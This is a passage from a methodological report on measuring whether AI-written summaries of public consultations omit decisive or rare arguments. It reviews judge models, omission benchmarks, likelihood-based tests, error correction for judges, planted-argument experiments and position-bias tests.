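*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested several such methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a particular fact, and the other was the same summary with that fact edited out. The paper measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact than to a randomly chosen summary that includes it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

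The best entailment model scored 0.640. Counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary scored 0.609, so the entailment model added little. A method based on embeddings scored 0.501, no better than guessing. This is only indirect evidence about embedding similarity, because the method looks for parts of the source that the summary doesn't cover rather than comparing single arguments with single sentences, and the researchers ran their own version of it.

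The test was hard because many edits were small. In the paper's examples, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share", and "six years" became "several years". These methods would probably do better when a whole argument is missing. But the results suggest they are poor at spotting vague sentences, which are likely to be common in summaries of thousands of submissions.

### Prompted judge models

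A judge model is usually a general-purpose language model given a question such as "Does this summary state that the deed forbids housing on the site?" It can recognise paraphrases that simpler methods miss, and it is cheap. Lin and colleagues paid about 3 cents to check 100 sentences against a summary using GPT-5-mini, and 13 cents using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Checking 300 arguments at those prices would cost less than a dollar.

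The question the judge is asked matters a great deal. Several studies suggest that models do badly when they are given the submissions and the summary without the inventory and asked whether anything important is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify the missing lines when given an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The 4,302 tests used poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software code. The score, F1, combines precision and recall, so a model could not do well by listing every line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 per cent. It scored 95 per cent on the numbers and 87 per cent on the poems, but only 31 per cent on the code. GPT-4.1 averaged 49 per cent.

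Models found additions much more easily than omissions. Three models scored nearly 99.5 per cent when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, but between 30 and 74 per cent when lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on the relevant parts of their input, because a deleted line leaves nothing for it to pick out. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the three models' average scores from 67 to 83 per cent, from 36 to 52, and from 40 to 62. A tester cannot use this fix, because they would already need to know where the gaps are.

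These models are now old. The benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists 14 models, with a top score of 71.2. A leaderboard page, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has a May 2026 entry for a pipeline that combined code with the even older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 99 per cent on poems, 100 per cent on numbers and 45 per cent on code changes. A leaderboard entry is weak evidence, but the first two scores are plausible because a short program can compare two texts line by line, and current models can write and run one. A high score on AbsenceBench would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model finds omissions in a summary, where hardly anything matches the source word for word.

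More capable models may also find more omissions partly by suggesting more of them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on lists of answers with either two wrong entries added or two right ones removed. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, caught 86 per cent of the wrong entries and 15 per cent of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version found 37.5 per cent of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct. If a judge did this on a consultation, real omissions would be hard to pick out from the invented ones.

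Fox and colleagues give a better idea of how more recent models handle prose. They made pairs of notes of medical appointments, one correct and one with a single error. The error was an omission in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A judge model scored each note against a transcript of the appointment. Across eight versions of the judge, the note with an added or altered fact scored below the correct note 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Rewording the instruction, asking eight times and using software to improve the prompt made little difference. Two of the judge versions showed the same weakness with omissions when the researchers ran them on a Gemini model.

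Listing the facts in the transcript and then asking about each one separately helped most. On a subset of the pairs, this raised success on omissions from 57 to 79 per cent. Giving the judge the same kind of list but still asking for a single overall score reached only 63 per cent, so most of the gain came from the separate questions. Letting the judge reason at length without the list before giving an overall score reached 67 per cent.

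In practice a judge sees only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The table shows how often four of the judges flagged notes with an omission and how often they wrongly flagged correct notes.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Overall yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
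| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check each, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last prompt cost 4.6 cents per note, about a tenth of the price of checking each fact separately. But separate checks show which facts are missing, while the single prompt returned only a score.

Even the best of these judges missed most of the flawed notes. Some misses are understandable, because in 57 of the 293 notes the fact still appeared somewhere else, and the single prompt flagged only four of those. But where the researchers had removed the fact completely, it flagged only 53 per cent. Testing a consultation summary is easier in one respect, because the inventory already exists and the judge doesn't have to work out what to look for. Fox and colleagues work for a company that runs its own judge model, but they report a poor score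 for it, 52 per cent on omissions.

The study also supports listing the missing decisive arguments instead of relying on a coverage percentage. Correct notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent. The gap is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. Flagging notes whose coverage fell below a threshold caught 7.6 per cent of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical caught 20.6 per cent with the same rate of false alarms.

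Asking separate questions does not guarantee good answers. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried one method that asked a small open model whether the summary covered a named fact, then averaged the answer with an entailment score. It reached an AUROC of only 0.622. DeliberationJudge, a specialised judge model covered in the next section, correlates with human ratings at only about 0.48. A tester therefore has to measure a judge's errors before relying on it.

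### Changing a fact in the source

The methods so far look for the argument in the summary. COVERAGE-TRACE instead changes the source and measures whether the summary still fits it. It relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text. The method has four steps:

1. Put the source into a language model, with an instruction to summarise it faithfully, and compute how likely the existing summary is as the answer. The calculation uses the average logarithm of the probabilities, so that long and short summaries are comparable.
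2. Change one fact in the source to a plausible alternative, for example from "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds".
3. Compute the likelihood of the same summary again, without changing a word of it.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, and average the result over up to three different replacements.

If the summary mentions three quarters, its likelihood should fall because it fits the altered source badly. If it mentions only "a large share", its likelihood should hardly change, so a small fall is evidence that the summary omitted the figure.

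With this method, Karkehabadi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 on their 80 pairs, depending on which of four open models computed the likelihoods. The best text-only method, the entailment model, reached 0.64. The researchers also checked that their method responded to the right fact. When they gave each summary a replacement meant for another, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55. Deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to guessing. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so choosing replacements carefully may be unnecessary.

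The method had more trouble with wording. In one case, replacing "simple" in the source with "straightforward" reversed which of the two summaries appeared to omit the fact. The researchers then measured the average effect of such harmless rewordings and subtracted it from the effect of changing the fact. On the 76 pairs that had a usable rewording, AUROC was 0.59 to 0.62. The closest comparison is the single-replacement version of the method, which scored 0.71 to 0.78 on all 80 pairs. After the adjustment, the method did no better than the entailment model, so much of its apparent advantage seems to have come from matching words.

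Of the benchmark's 80 pairs, 12 had construction errors and another 16 needed human review. Excluding the 12 barely changed the results. Several of the competing methods were the researchers' own adaptations, which may have performed worse than the originals.

The method would also be awkward to use on a whole consultation. The sources in the experiment were at most 3,500 characters long. Testing an argument that 600 people made would require 600 consistent edits, and editing one submission among thousands would probably barely change the summary's likelihood. The method seems better suited to rare arguments. A tester could take only the two submissions that mention the deed, change "forbids housing" to "forbids shops", and see whether the summary becomes less likely. Since the method fails in different ways from a judge model, it could be used to check the judge's results on the most important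 arguments.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

All of these methods need someone to decide which arguments to look for. OmitEHR tries to learn what to look for by using the short summaries that hospital doctors already write of each patient's stay. Each summary shows which parts of the record the doctor thought worth including.

Lin and colleagues had a language model label 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital admissions according to whether the doctor's summary reflected each one. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those labels from the record alone. Given a new patient's record and an AI-written summary of it, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences from the record a doctor would be most likely to include. A judge model checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR lists any it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

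Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries. They also reviewed ten from a rival system, in which a language model rated the importance of every sentence.

| Result for 250 candidates from each system | OmitEHR | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor confirmed the omission | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both doctors confirmed the omission | 28.4% | 6.8% |

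OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, around a sixth of the price of the rival system. Labelling the training data cost another $678. The doctors rejected candidates mostly because they thought them unimportant, and less often because the summary already covered them. This suggests that deciding what matters was harder than checking whether the summary included it.

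The study measured precision but not recall. To find the omissions that OmitEHR did not list, the doctors would have had to read every record in full, about 580 sentences per admission.

Consultations lack comparable training data. The UK government runs around 500 consultations a year, so it would take ten years to produce as many summaries as there were admissions in Lin and colleagues' data. Hospital summaries also share the same purpose, so what a doctor included for one patient is a fair guide to what matters for the next. But a summary of submissions about vaping is little help in judging what matters in a consultation about water companies.

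Even with enough data, a model would learn to imitate the officials who wrote the old summaries. If they left out rare arguments, the model would treat those arguments as unimportant. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries may also leave out important information. Such omissions would matter more in consultations, because a decisive argument is often one that officials did not expect. The approach might still work for decisions that recur in a similar form, such as planning applications, if experts first checked the old summaries against the submissions.

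### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Some verdicts will be wrong whichever method the tester uses. If the tester knows how often this happens, they can correct the overall coverage figure.

Suppose a judge model accepts 95 per cent of the arguments that the summary covers. This is its sensitivity. It also rejects 70 per cent of the arguments that the summary omits, which is its specificity, so it wrongly accepts the other 30 per cent. The observed coverage is then a mixture of correct and incorrect acceptances:

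observed coverage = 0.95 × true coverage + 0.30 × (1 − true coverage)

Rearranging this gives the true coverage:

true coverage = (observed coverage − 0.30) ÷ 0.65

If the judge reports coverage of 80 per cent, the true figure is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77 per cent. If it reports 40 per cent, the true figure is 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15 per cent. The second correction is much larger because a poor summary omits more arguments that the judge can wrongly accept. In the second case, out of 100 arguments, the judge would correctly accept about 14 of the 15 that the summary covers and wrongly accept about 26 of the 85 that it omits. Even a summary that covered nothing would score 30 per cent, so uncorrected scores make bad summaries look much closer to good ones than they are.

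For any judge, the formula is:

true coverage = (observed coverage + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and show how to calculate its margin of error. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the arguments. Suppose they label 100 covered arguments and 100 omitted ones, and the inventory has 300 entries. Their formula then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 87 per cent for the 77 per cent estimate, and of zero to about 29 per cent for the 15 per cent estimate.

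In the second case, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how often the judge accepts omitted arguments. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten of each kind, and then putting most of the remaining effort into whichever kind contributes more uncertainty, which for a poor summary is the omitted arguments.

With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether items recommended by AI were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

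A tester who needs more omitted arguments could create them by deleting sentences from a copy of the summary. But clean deletions may be easier to detect than the omissions a model makes, which often leave a vague sentence behind. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the best of the eight judges ranked 69 per cent of pairs correctly when no trace of the fact remained, and 61 per cent when a fragment remained. A specificity estimate from clean deletions alone would probably be too high, and so would the corrected coverage.

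The tester should also measure the judge's errors separately for each summary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same error rates to correct two models' scores can reverse the comparison between them. The weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies any difference between its error rates for the two models. In a test on biology questions, one judge could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well for one model but hardly at all for the other.

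The same thing could easily happen with summaries. Suppose summary A covers 50 per cent of the arguments in clear prose, and summary B covers 40 per cent but is full of vague sentences. The judge correctly recognises 95 per cent of the arguments each summary covers, but it also wrongly accepts 30 per cent of those missing from A and 50 per cent of those missing from B. It therefore reports coverage of 62.5 per cent for A and 68 per cent for B. If the tester corrects both figures using the error rates for A, they become 50 per cent for A and 58 per cent for B, so the vaguer and less complete summary still scores higher.

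The correction also can't identify which arguments the judge wrongly accepted. If the inventory contains five decisive arguments, a person should look for each one in the summary and note the sentence that expresses it. That takes a few minutes, and it would show that "Some respondents raised legal concerns" does not mention the deed.

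## Testing what happens to rare arguments

Coverage figures are least reliable for rare arguments, because the inventory may not contain them. A tester can avoid this problem by writing new arguments, inserting each one into a known number of submissions, and checking which of them appear in the summary.

### The planted-argument test

Suppose the swimming pool consultation received 5,000 submissions. A planted argument might be that a high-pressure gas main runs under the site and the safety regulator doesn't allow housing above it. The test has six steps:

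1. Write a set of arguments that no real submission contains. Make some decisive, like the gas main, and others minor, such as the loss of a Sunday car boot sale. Ask experts to confirm which are decisive.
2. Choose how many submissions will make each argument, for example 1, 3, 10 or 50 of the 5,000. Word each submission differently, because software that removes duplicates could otherwise reduce 50 copies to one.
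3. Put these submissions into a copy of the consultation in place of the same number of ordinary ones, chosen at random, so that the total stays at 5,000.
4. Summarise this copy several times, putting the submissions in a new random order each time in case order affects the result.
5. Check every summary for every planted argument, and record vague mentions separately from clear ones.
6. Plot the share of arguments that survived against the number of submissions that made them, with one line for decisive arguments and another for minor ones.

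A short summary should drop most of the minor arguments that only one person makes, so a low line for those arguments is acceptable. The line for decisive arguments should stay high even when only one submission in 5,000 contains the argument. If the two lines coincide, the model is probably selecting arguments by how often they appear, regardless of how much they matter to the decision.

If 50 submissions mention the gas main and one mentions a colony of bats, the summary may include the gas main because it is more striking rather than just because more submissions mention it. To separate the two effects, the tester can make several versions of the consultation and rotate the arguments through them, so that each argument appears at every level of prevalence, each in one version.

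The tester also has to control for length, style and plausibility. Planted submissions should be about as long as real ones, because an argument is easier to notice in a short text. The argument should also take up a similar share of the text at every level. Text written by a model may stand out among hurried comments from residents, so the tester can ask people to pick out the planted submissions from real ones, and rewrite them if people do better than chance. A model may also leave out a claim because it looks false, which is a different fault from overlooking it. Experts can rate how believable each argument is beforehand, which lets the tester compare arguments with similar ratings.

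Models are trained on a good deal of text about planning disputes, so a summary might mention flood risk even if nobody raised it. The tester can measure how often this happens by having the model summarise the consultation without the planted arguments. The tester can also give the model only the council's proposal, ask it to list likely objections, and avoid planting anything on the list.

### How many arguments to plant

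If a tester plants 60 different arguments and all of them reach the summary, the true omission rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of losing none of the 60 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test therefore rules out omission rates above about 5 per cent, but nothing lower. For any number of arguments, n, with none lost:

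highest omission rate still possible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Arguments planted, none lost | Highest omission rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Losing just one argument out of 60 raises the limit from 5 per cent to nearly 8.

The calculation applies to each level of prevalence separately. If the tester splits 60 arguments evenly among four levels, each level has 15, and even if the summaries omit none of those 15, the true omission rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. The arguments also have to differ from one another. Testing six arguments in ten summaries each gives 60 results, but if the model tends to ignore points about property law, the six may not include one. Repeated runs show how much chance affects whether a summary includes a given argument, but they can't replace a wider range of arguments.

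It is better to make 60 versions of the consultation, with one argument planted at each of the four levels (1, 3, 10 and 50 submissions). Each version then needs only 64 planted submissions, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Planting 60 arguments at every level in a single consultation would take 3,840 submissions, more than three-quarters of the total, and the planted arguments would compete mainly with one another for space.

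With three runs per version, the tester needs 180 summaries, each covering about half a million words of submissions if submissions average 100 words. An agency probably wouldn't do this for every consultation, but a supplier could do it for each new version of a tool. People could check the summaries, since each has only four planted arguments to look for. At a minute per argument, the checking would take 12 hours.

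### Planting in artificial documents

No published study appears to have planted decisive arguments in a real consultation and counted how many reached the summary. *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent. Earlier tests hid a single piece of information in a long document and asked a model to find it, which several models could do almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues wanted a task that also required models to combine information from many documents.

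The test used ten collections of about 100 documents each, half of them conversations and half news articles, all written by language models. Each collection contained about 62 planted "insights", specific statements such as a student's recommendation of a particular meditation app. A model then summarised what the documents said about one subtopic, such as coping with exam stress, in bullet points that cited the documents. Each subtopic had about seven insights. A summary scored 100 for each insight it covered fully, 50 for each it covered partly and 0 for each it missed, and its coverage score was the average.

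Nine models read whole collections at once, and their average coverage ranged from 44.5 to 76.2 per cent. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and its coverage rose to 81.4 per cent when it read only the documents relevant to the subtopic. Two people who did the same task covered 74.5 per cent. The model was much worse than they were at citing the right documents, scoring 51 against their 74.

These models are long out of date, but the scoring method still works for consultations. Coverage scores from different people correlated at 0.77, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.72. Scoring 200 summaries cost about $7 with GPT-4o and $325 with people.

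However, the test doesn't show what happens to rare arguments. Every insight appears in at least 5 of about 100 documents, the same share as 250 of 5,000 submissions. The instructions also told the model how many bullet points to write, which matched the number of insights. A model summarising a consultation gets no such hint and has to leave out most of what it reads.

### DeliberationBank and DeliberationJudge

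The main recent test with real opinions uses no planted arguments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, which contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions asked people to take one of two sides, for example on whether the government should provide basic health insurance. The others were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

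Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each summary. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, said whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary.

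None of these 4,500 people had contributed to the opinions the models summarised. Their ratings show how close a summary came to a person's view, whether or not anyone in the input had expressed that view. A low representation rating could therefore mean either that the model left the view out or that the view was not in the input.

General-purpose models agreed poorly with the human ratings, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings. It takes a question, an opinion and a summary, and produces four scores between 0 and 1. On the remaining 900 sets, its representation scores correlated at 0.47 with the human ratings. On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation was only 0.20. An agency consulting on water or vaping could not rely on DeliberationJudge without collecting new ratings.

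The researchers used DeliberationJudge to test 18 models, scoring each summary against every opinion the model had received. The averages across all four scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Since such different models scored so similarly, the measure may not be very sensitive to what a summary contains.

Scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off up to the maximum of 300. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger inputs. But the rise is odd if the scores are supposed to reflect omissions, because a summary has room for all ten opinions, so scores should be highest there and fall as the input grows. The levelling off also doesn't show that omissions stop increasing. If the same share of opinions is left out at 300 as at 100, the average score stays level while the number of omitted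 opinions triples.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI's effect on people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and treated those who said yes as a self-declared minority.

They also identified a minority statistically, using embeddings. They measured how crowded the area around each opinion was and compared it with the areas around its 20 nearest neighbours. An opinion in an unusually empty area counted as an outlier. On tariffs, they did this separately for positive, negative and neutral opinions, and selected the most unusual tenth of each group. On AI, they first sorted the opinions into eight topics.

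The table shows how much lower each group scored for representation than everyone else when the models summarised all 1,000 opinions.

| Group | Tariffs | AI's effect on people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistically detected minority | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random group of the same size as the detected minority | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The researchers repeated the statistical method on all ten original questions, using 300 opinions for each. The detected minorities scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 for random groups, and the gap appeared for every model.

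The two methods selected largely different people. The overlap between the two minorities was 0.09 for tariffs and 0.10 for AI, on the 0-to-1 measure that Najera and colleagues used for labels. Two groups of 100 drawn at random from 1,000 people would score about 0.05. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote ordinary things, such as that it was too early to know the effect of tariffs. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, neither of whom saw their own opinion as unusual.

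### What a small gap in scores can show

The gap of 0.02 to 0.08 is larger than it looks, because people's ratings of single summaries use only the middle half of the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers kept the two ends for strong preferences between summaries, so a rating of 1 out of 5 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. One point on the original scale is worth 0.125, which means minority opinions scored between about a sixth and two-thirds of a point lower.

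The average scores don't show how many opinions were missing. Suppose every opinion were either fully represented, scoring 0.75, or absent, scoring 0.25. A gap of 0.02 would then mean that minority opinions were absent 4 percentage points more often than other opinions, and a gap of 0.08 would mean 16 points. But the same gaps could arise if every minority opinion appeared in a slightly weaker form and none was missing. A person could check how many of the 108 outliers on tariffs are missing by looking for each one in a summary, which would take about four hours at two minutes each.

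The judge's errors make the gap harder to interpret. A judge that predicts ratings poorly tends to give everything a score near the average, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But DeliberationJudge may also give lower scores to unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them. The random groups rule out chance and group size as explanations, but they consist mostly of ordinary opinions, so they can't rule out this bias.

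A low score doesn't necessarily mean the summary is at fault, either. A good summary of how AI has changed people's lives would probably leave out the mention of kombucha. The study didn't identify decisive arguments, and its instructions to the models asked only for "an overall summary of the comments", which gave little reason to include rare points. The results are good evidence that models represent unusual opinions less well by default, but they don't show how often a model would omit a decisive point like the gas main.

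The study also has no human-written summaries for comparison. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on social media posts, reviews and transcripts, and found that both the models' summaries and the human reference summaries under-represented some groups. Human analysts might well leave out some of the planted arguments too, so it would be worth giving them a few versions of the consultation to summarize.

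### Why rare arguments drop out

The simplest reason a summary omits arguments is lack of space. If a consultation contains 300 arguments and the summary has room for 60, it must omit at least 240, however good the model is. The question is then how the model chooses which arguments to keep.

An AI summariser may treat an argument's frequency as a sign of its importance. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) write in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that many systems favour majority views in this way. They tested summaries of film reviews, in which critics often disagree about the plot or the acting. Some strong models, including GPT-5, represented the disagreement reasonably well when they had to weigh the reviews themselves, but other models did much worse.

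Their own method first reduces each review to positive or negative opinions on a fixed set of aspects, such as the script and the pacing. Software combines these opinions, and a language model puts the result into words. The method represented disagreement more consistently across models. But in a consultation it would discard people's reasons, just as stance analysis does.

Making a summary proportional wouldn't protect a rare argument either. *REFER* (2025) describes a system in which one model estimates how common each opinion is and others check and revise the summary to match. That could help a minority of 20 per cent that the summary would otherwise ignore. But if an argument appears in only one of 5,000 submissions (0.02 per cent), its proportional share of a 1,500-word summary is 0.3 words.

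A model may also merge a rare argument into a similar, more common one. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) compared how a language model and human analysts labelled passages and grouped the labels into themes. The model gave each passage about as many labels as people did, but it used fewer distinct labels overall and grouped them into fewer, much larger themes than the human analyst did. The argument about the deed could likewise disappear into a theme such as "legal and procedural concerns".

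*In your own words* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that identifies themes in people's descriptions of their own gender, race and other characteristics. The software could learn only 32 themes. The researchers read 100 responses for each characteristic and looked for recurring points it had missed. Most of these appeared in only 1 to 10 per cent of responses, and the software had often merged them into broader themes. One per cent equals 50 submissions in 5,000, the most common level in the planted-argument test. The researchers could learn very little about rarer points from a sample of 100 responses.

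A rare argument may be left out of the summary even if it gets its own theme. In Najera and colleagues' study of food-assistance comments, Gemini produced 232 themes on average, but most of the comments fell into a small number of them. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is higher when comments are spread more evenly across themes. Gemini's entropy was 6.0 bits, the same as for 64 equally common themes. Mistral's 137 themes were equivalent to only about 36 equally common ones. An official who reads only the largest themes will see few of the rare arguments, even if the full list contains them.

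A more avoidable loss occurs when the list of themes comes from a sample of the submissions, as the expert rubric for the food-assistance comments did. Suppose an argument appears in 3 of 5,000 submissions and the sample contains 500. Each of the three submissions has a 90 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance that all three are left out is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The sample therefore has about a 27 per cent chance of containing the argument.

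| Submissions that make the argument, out of 5,000 | Chance that it appears in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The sample would need to contain about 63 per cent of all submissions to have a 95 per cent chance of including the argument that three people make. Whoever drafts the themes would still have to notice it. If a model turned such an argument into a theme half the time it appeared in the sample, the 27 per cent chance would fall to about 14 per cent.

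More careful sampling doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes choosing a sample that matches the full set of opinions in features such as sentiment, topic and emotion. This should keep the balance of support and opposition accurate. But the sample can match on these features and still leave out the deed, because a worried opponent who mentions it counts the same as any other worried opponent who writes about the same topic.

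### Which arguments models find salient

Two arguments that each appear in a single submission may have different chances of reaching the summary, because a model may detect some kinds of argument more easily than others. Two studies from 2026 suggest which kinds, although they tested models on writing arguments, not summarising them.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility.

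The researchers then told each model to make its essays as different from one another as possible. Together, the five models produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that a single writer had made. In the cleanliness debate, for example, only one model produced one writer's argument that religious purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred.

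A model that summarises submissions doesn't have to think of the arguments itself, so it should miss fewer. But the study also found that software that scores text favours common arguments. Six automatic evaluators, some of them trained on human preferences, compared essays whose arguments other writers shared with essays whose arguments were unique. They preferred the essays with shared arguments in 59 to 75 per cent of debates. If developers use similar evaluators to train or select summarising tools, the tools may also favour common arguments. This is another reason to ask a judge whether a summary contains a particular argument rather than which summary is better.

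In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from actual government consultations on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026. For 558 sets of proposals, they asked models how the rules should change and compared the answers with the real comments. Depending on the model and method, only 18 to 33 per cent of the models' claims matched a real commenter's. The kinds of argument also differed, as these figures for GPT-5-mini show.

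| Kind of argument | Share of human claims | Share of GPT-5-mini's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Normative, about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Based on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The models also underrepresented safety, which was the subject of about three-quarters of labour unions' claims but only 6 per cent of the models'. Their claims rarely opposed a proposal outright. GPT-5-mini's did so 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for human claims.

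Spangher and colleagues warn that a summarising tool that favoured procedure in the same way would give an agency the points a typical lawyer would have made, which the agency already knew. Their results give some reason to doubt that the preference would carry over so directly. Telling models to write as a union or another interested group barely changed the share of their claims that matched real ones, but giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised that share from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models mainly lacked information. A model that summarises a consultation has that information in its input.

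The planted-argument test could show whether summarising tools share this preference. In the pool consultation, one planted submission could object that the council skipped a required notice. Another could come from a lifeguard who has seen the ground beside the pool sink every winter. If experts consider both arguments decisive and equally plausible, a tool without the preference should include them in its summaries equally often. A tester would need many such pairs, because the result for a single pair could depend on the particular arguments.

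## Testing whether order, length and authorship change the summary

The planted-argument test measures how often an argument appears in the summary, but that may also depend on things unrelated to the argument, such as when the submission arrived. To check for this, a permutation test changes one thing that shouldn't matter, keeps the submissions otherwise the same, and summarises them again. The tester then checks whether coverage changed by more than it does when unchanged submissions are summarised again.

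That last comparison is necessary because an argument that disappears after the tester reorders the submissions might have been dropped anyway. Only repeated runs on identical input can show how often that happens.

### One argument in ten positions

Suppose one of the 5,000 submissions about the swimming pool mentions the gas main. The tester places it at position 250, in the middle of the first tenth of the input, and has the model summarise the consultation 20 times. The tester then moves it to position 750, and so on up to 4,750, leaving the other submissions in their original order. This takes 200 summaries, which might give these results:

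| Position of the submission | Summaries that mention the gas main, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 14 |
| 750 | 11 |
| 1,250 | 9 |
| 1,750 | 8 |
| 2,250 | 7 |
| 2,750 | 7 |
| 3,250 | 8 |
| 3,750 | 9 |
| 4,250 | 12 |
| 4,750 | 15 |

The argument survives in 15 of 20 runs in the best position and 7 of 20 in the worst, a gap of 40 percentage points. This gap is weaker evidence that position matters than its size suggests, because even if the argument had a 50 per cent chance of surviving in every position, the best and worst of the ten positions would typically differ by about seven runs.

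To judge the whole pattern, a computer can randomly reassign the 200 results to the ten positions thousands of times and measure how much the totals vary each time. In this example, about one shuffle in ten produces totals that vary as much as the real ones, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Earlier research suggests that models neglect the middle of long inputs, so a narrower test compares the middle positions with those near the ends. The argument appeared in 52 of 80 summaries (65 per cent) when it was in one of the two positions nearest each end, and in 48 of 120 (40 per cent) when it was in one of the six middle positions. Only about one shuffle in 1,000 produces a gap that large. But the tester has to choose this comparison before seeing the results, because someone who looks through ten numbers for a pattern will usually find one.

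The result would apply only to one argument in one arrangement of submissions. A striking submission next to the one about the gas main might make the tool less likely to mention the gas main, so the tester should repeat the experiment with other arguments and with the remaining submissions in a different order. If the tool summarises in batches, the tester should move the submission only within its own batch, because moving it to another batch would also change which submissions it is summarised with.

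Order matters because submissions to a consultation rarely arrive in random order. Organisations that need time to commission technical evidence probably reply close to the deadline, and supporters of a campaign often write in the same few days. If an agency enters submissions by date, a summary that draws too heavily on one part of the input could over-represent one kind of respondent.

### Position bias when models answer questions

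Position bias occurs when a text's place in the input affects whether its content reaches the output. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, because an answer is easier to mark than a summary. In the best-known study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when it was in the middle.

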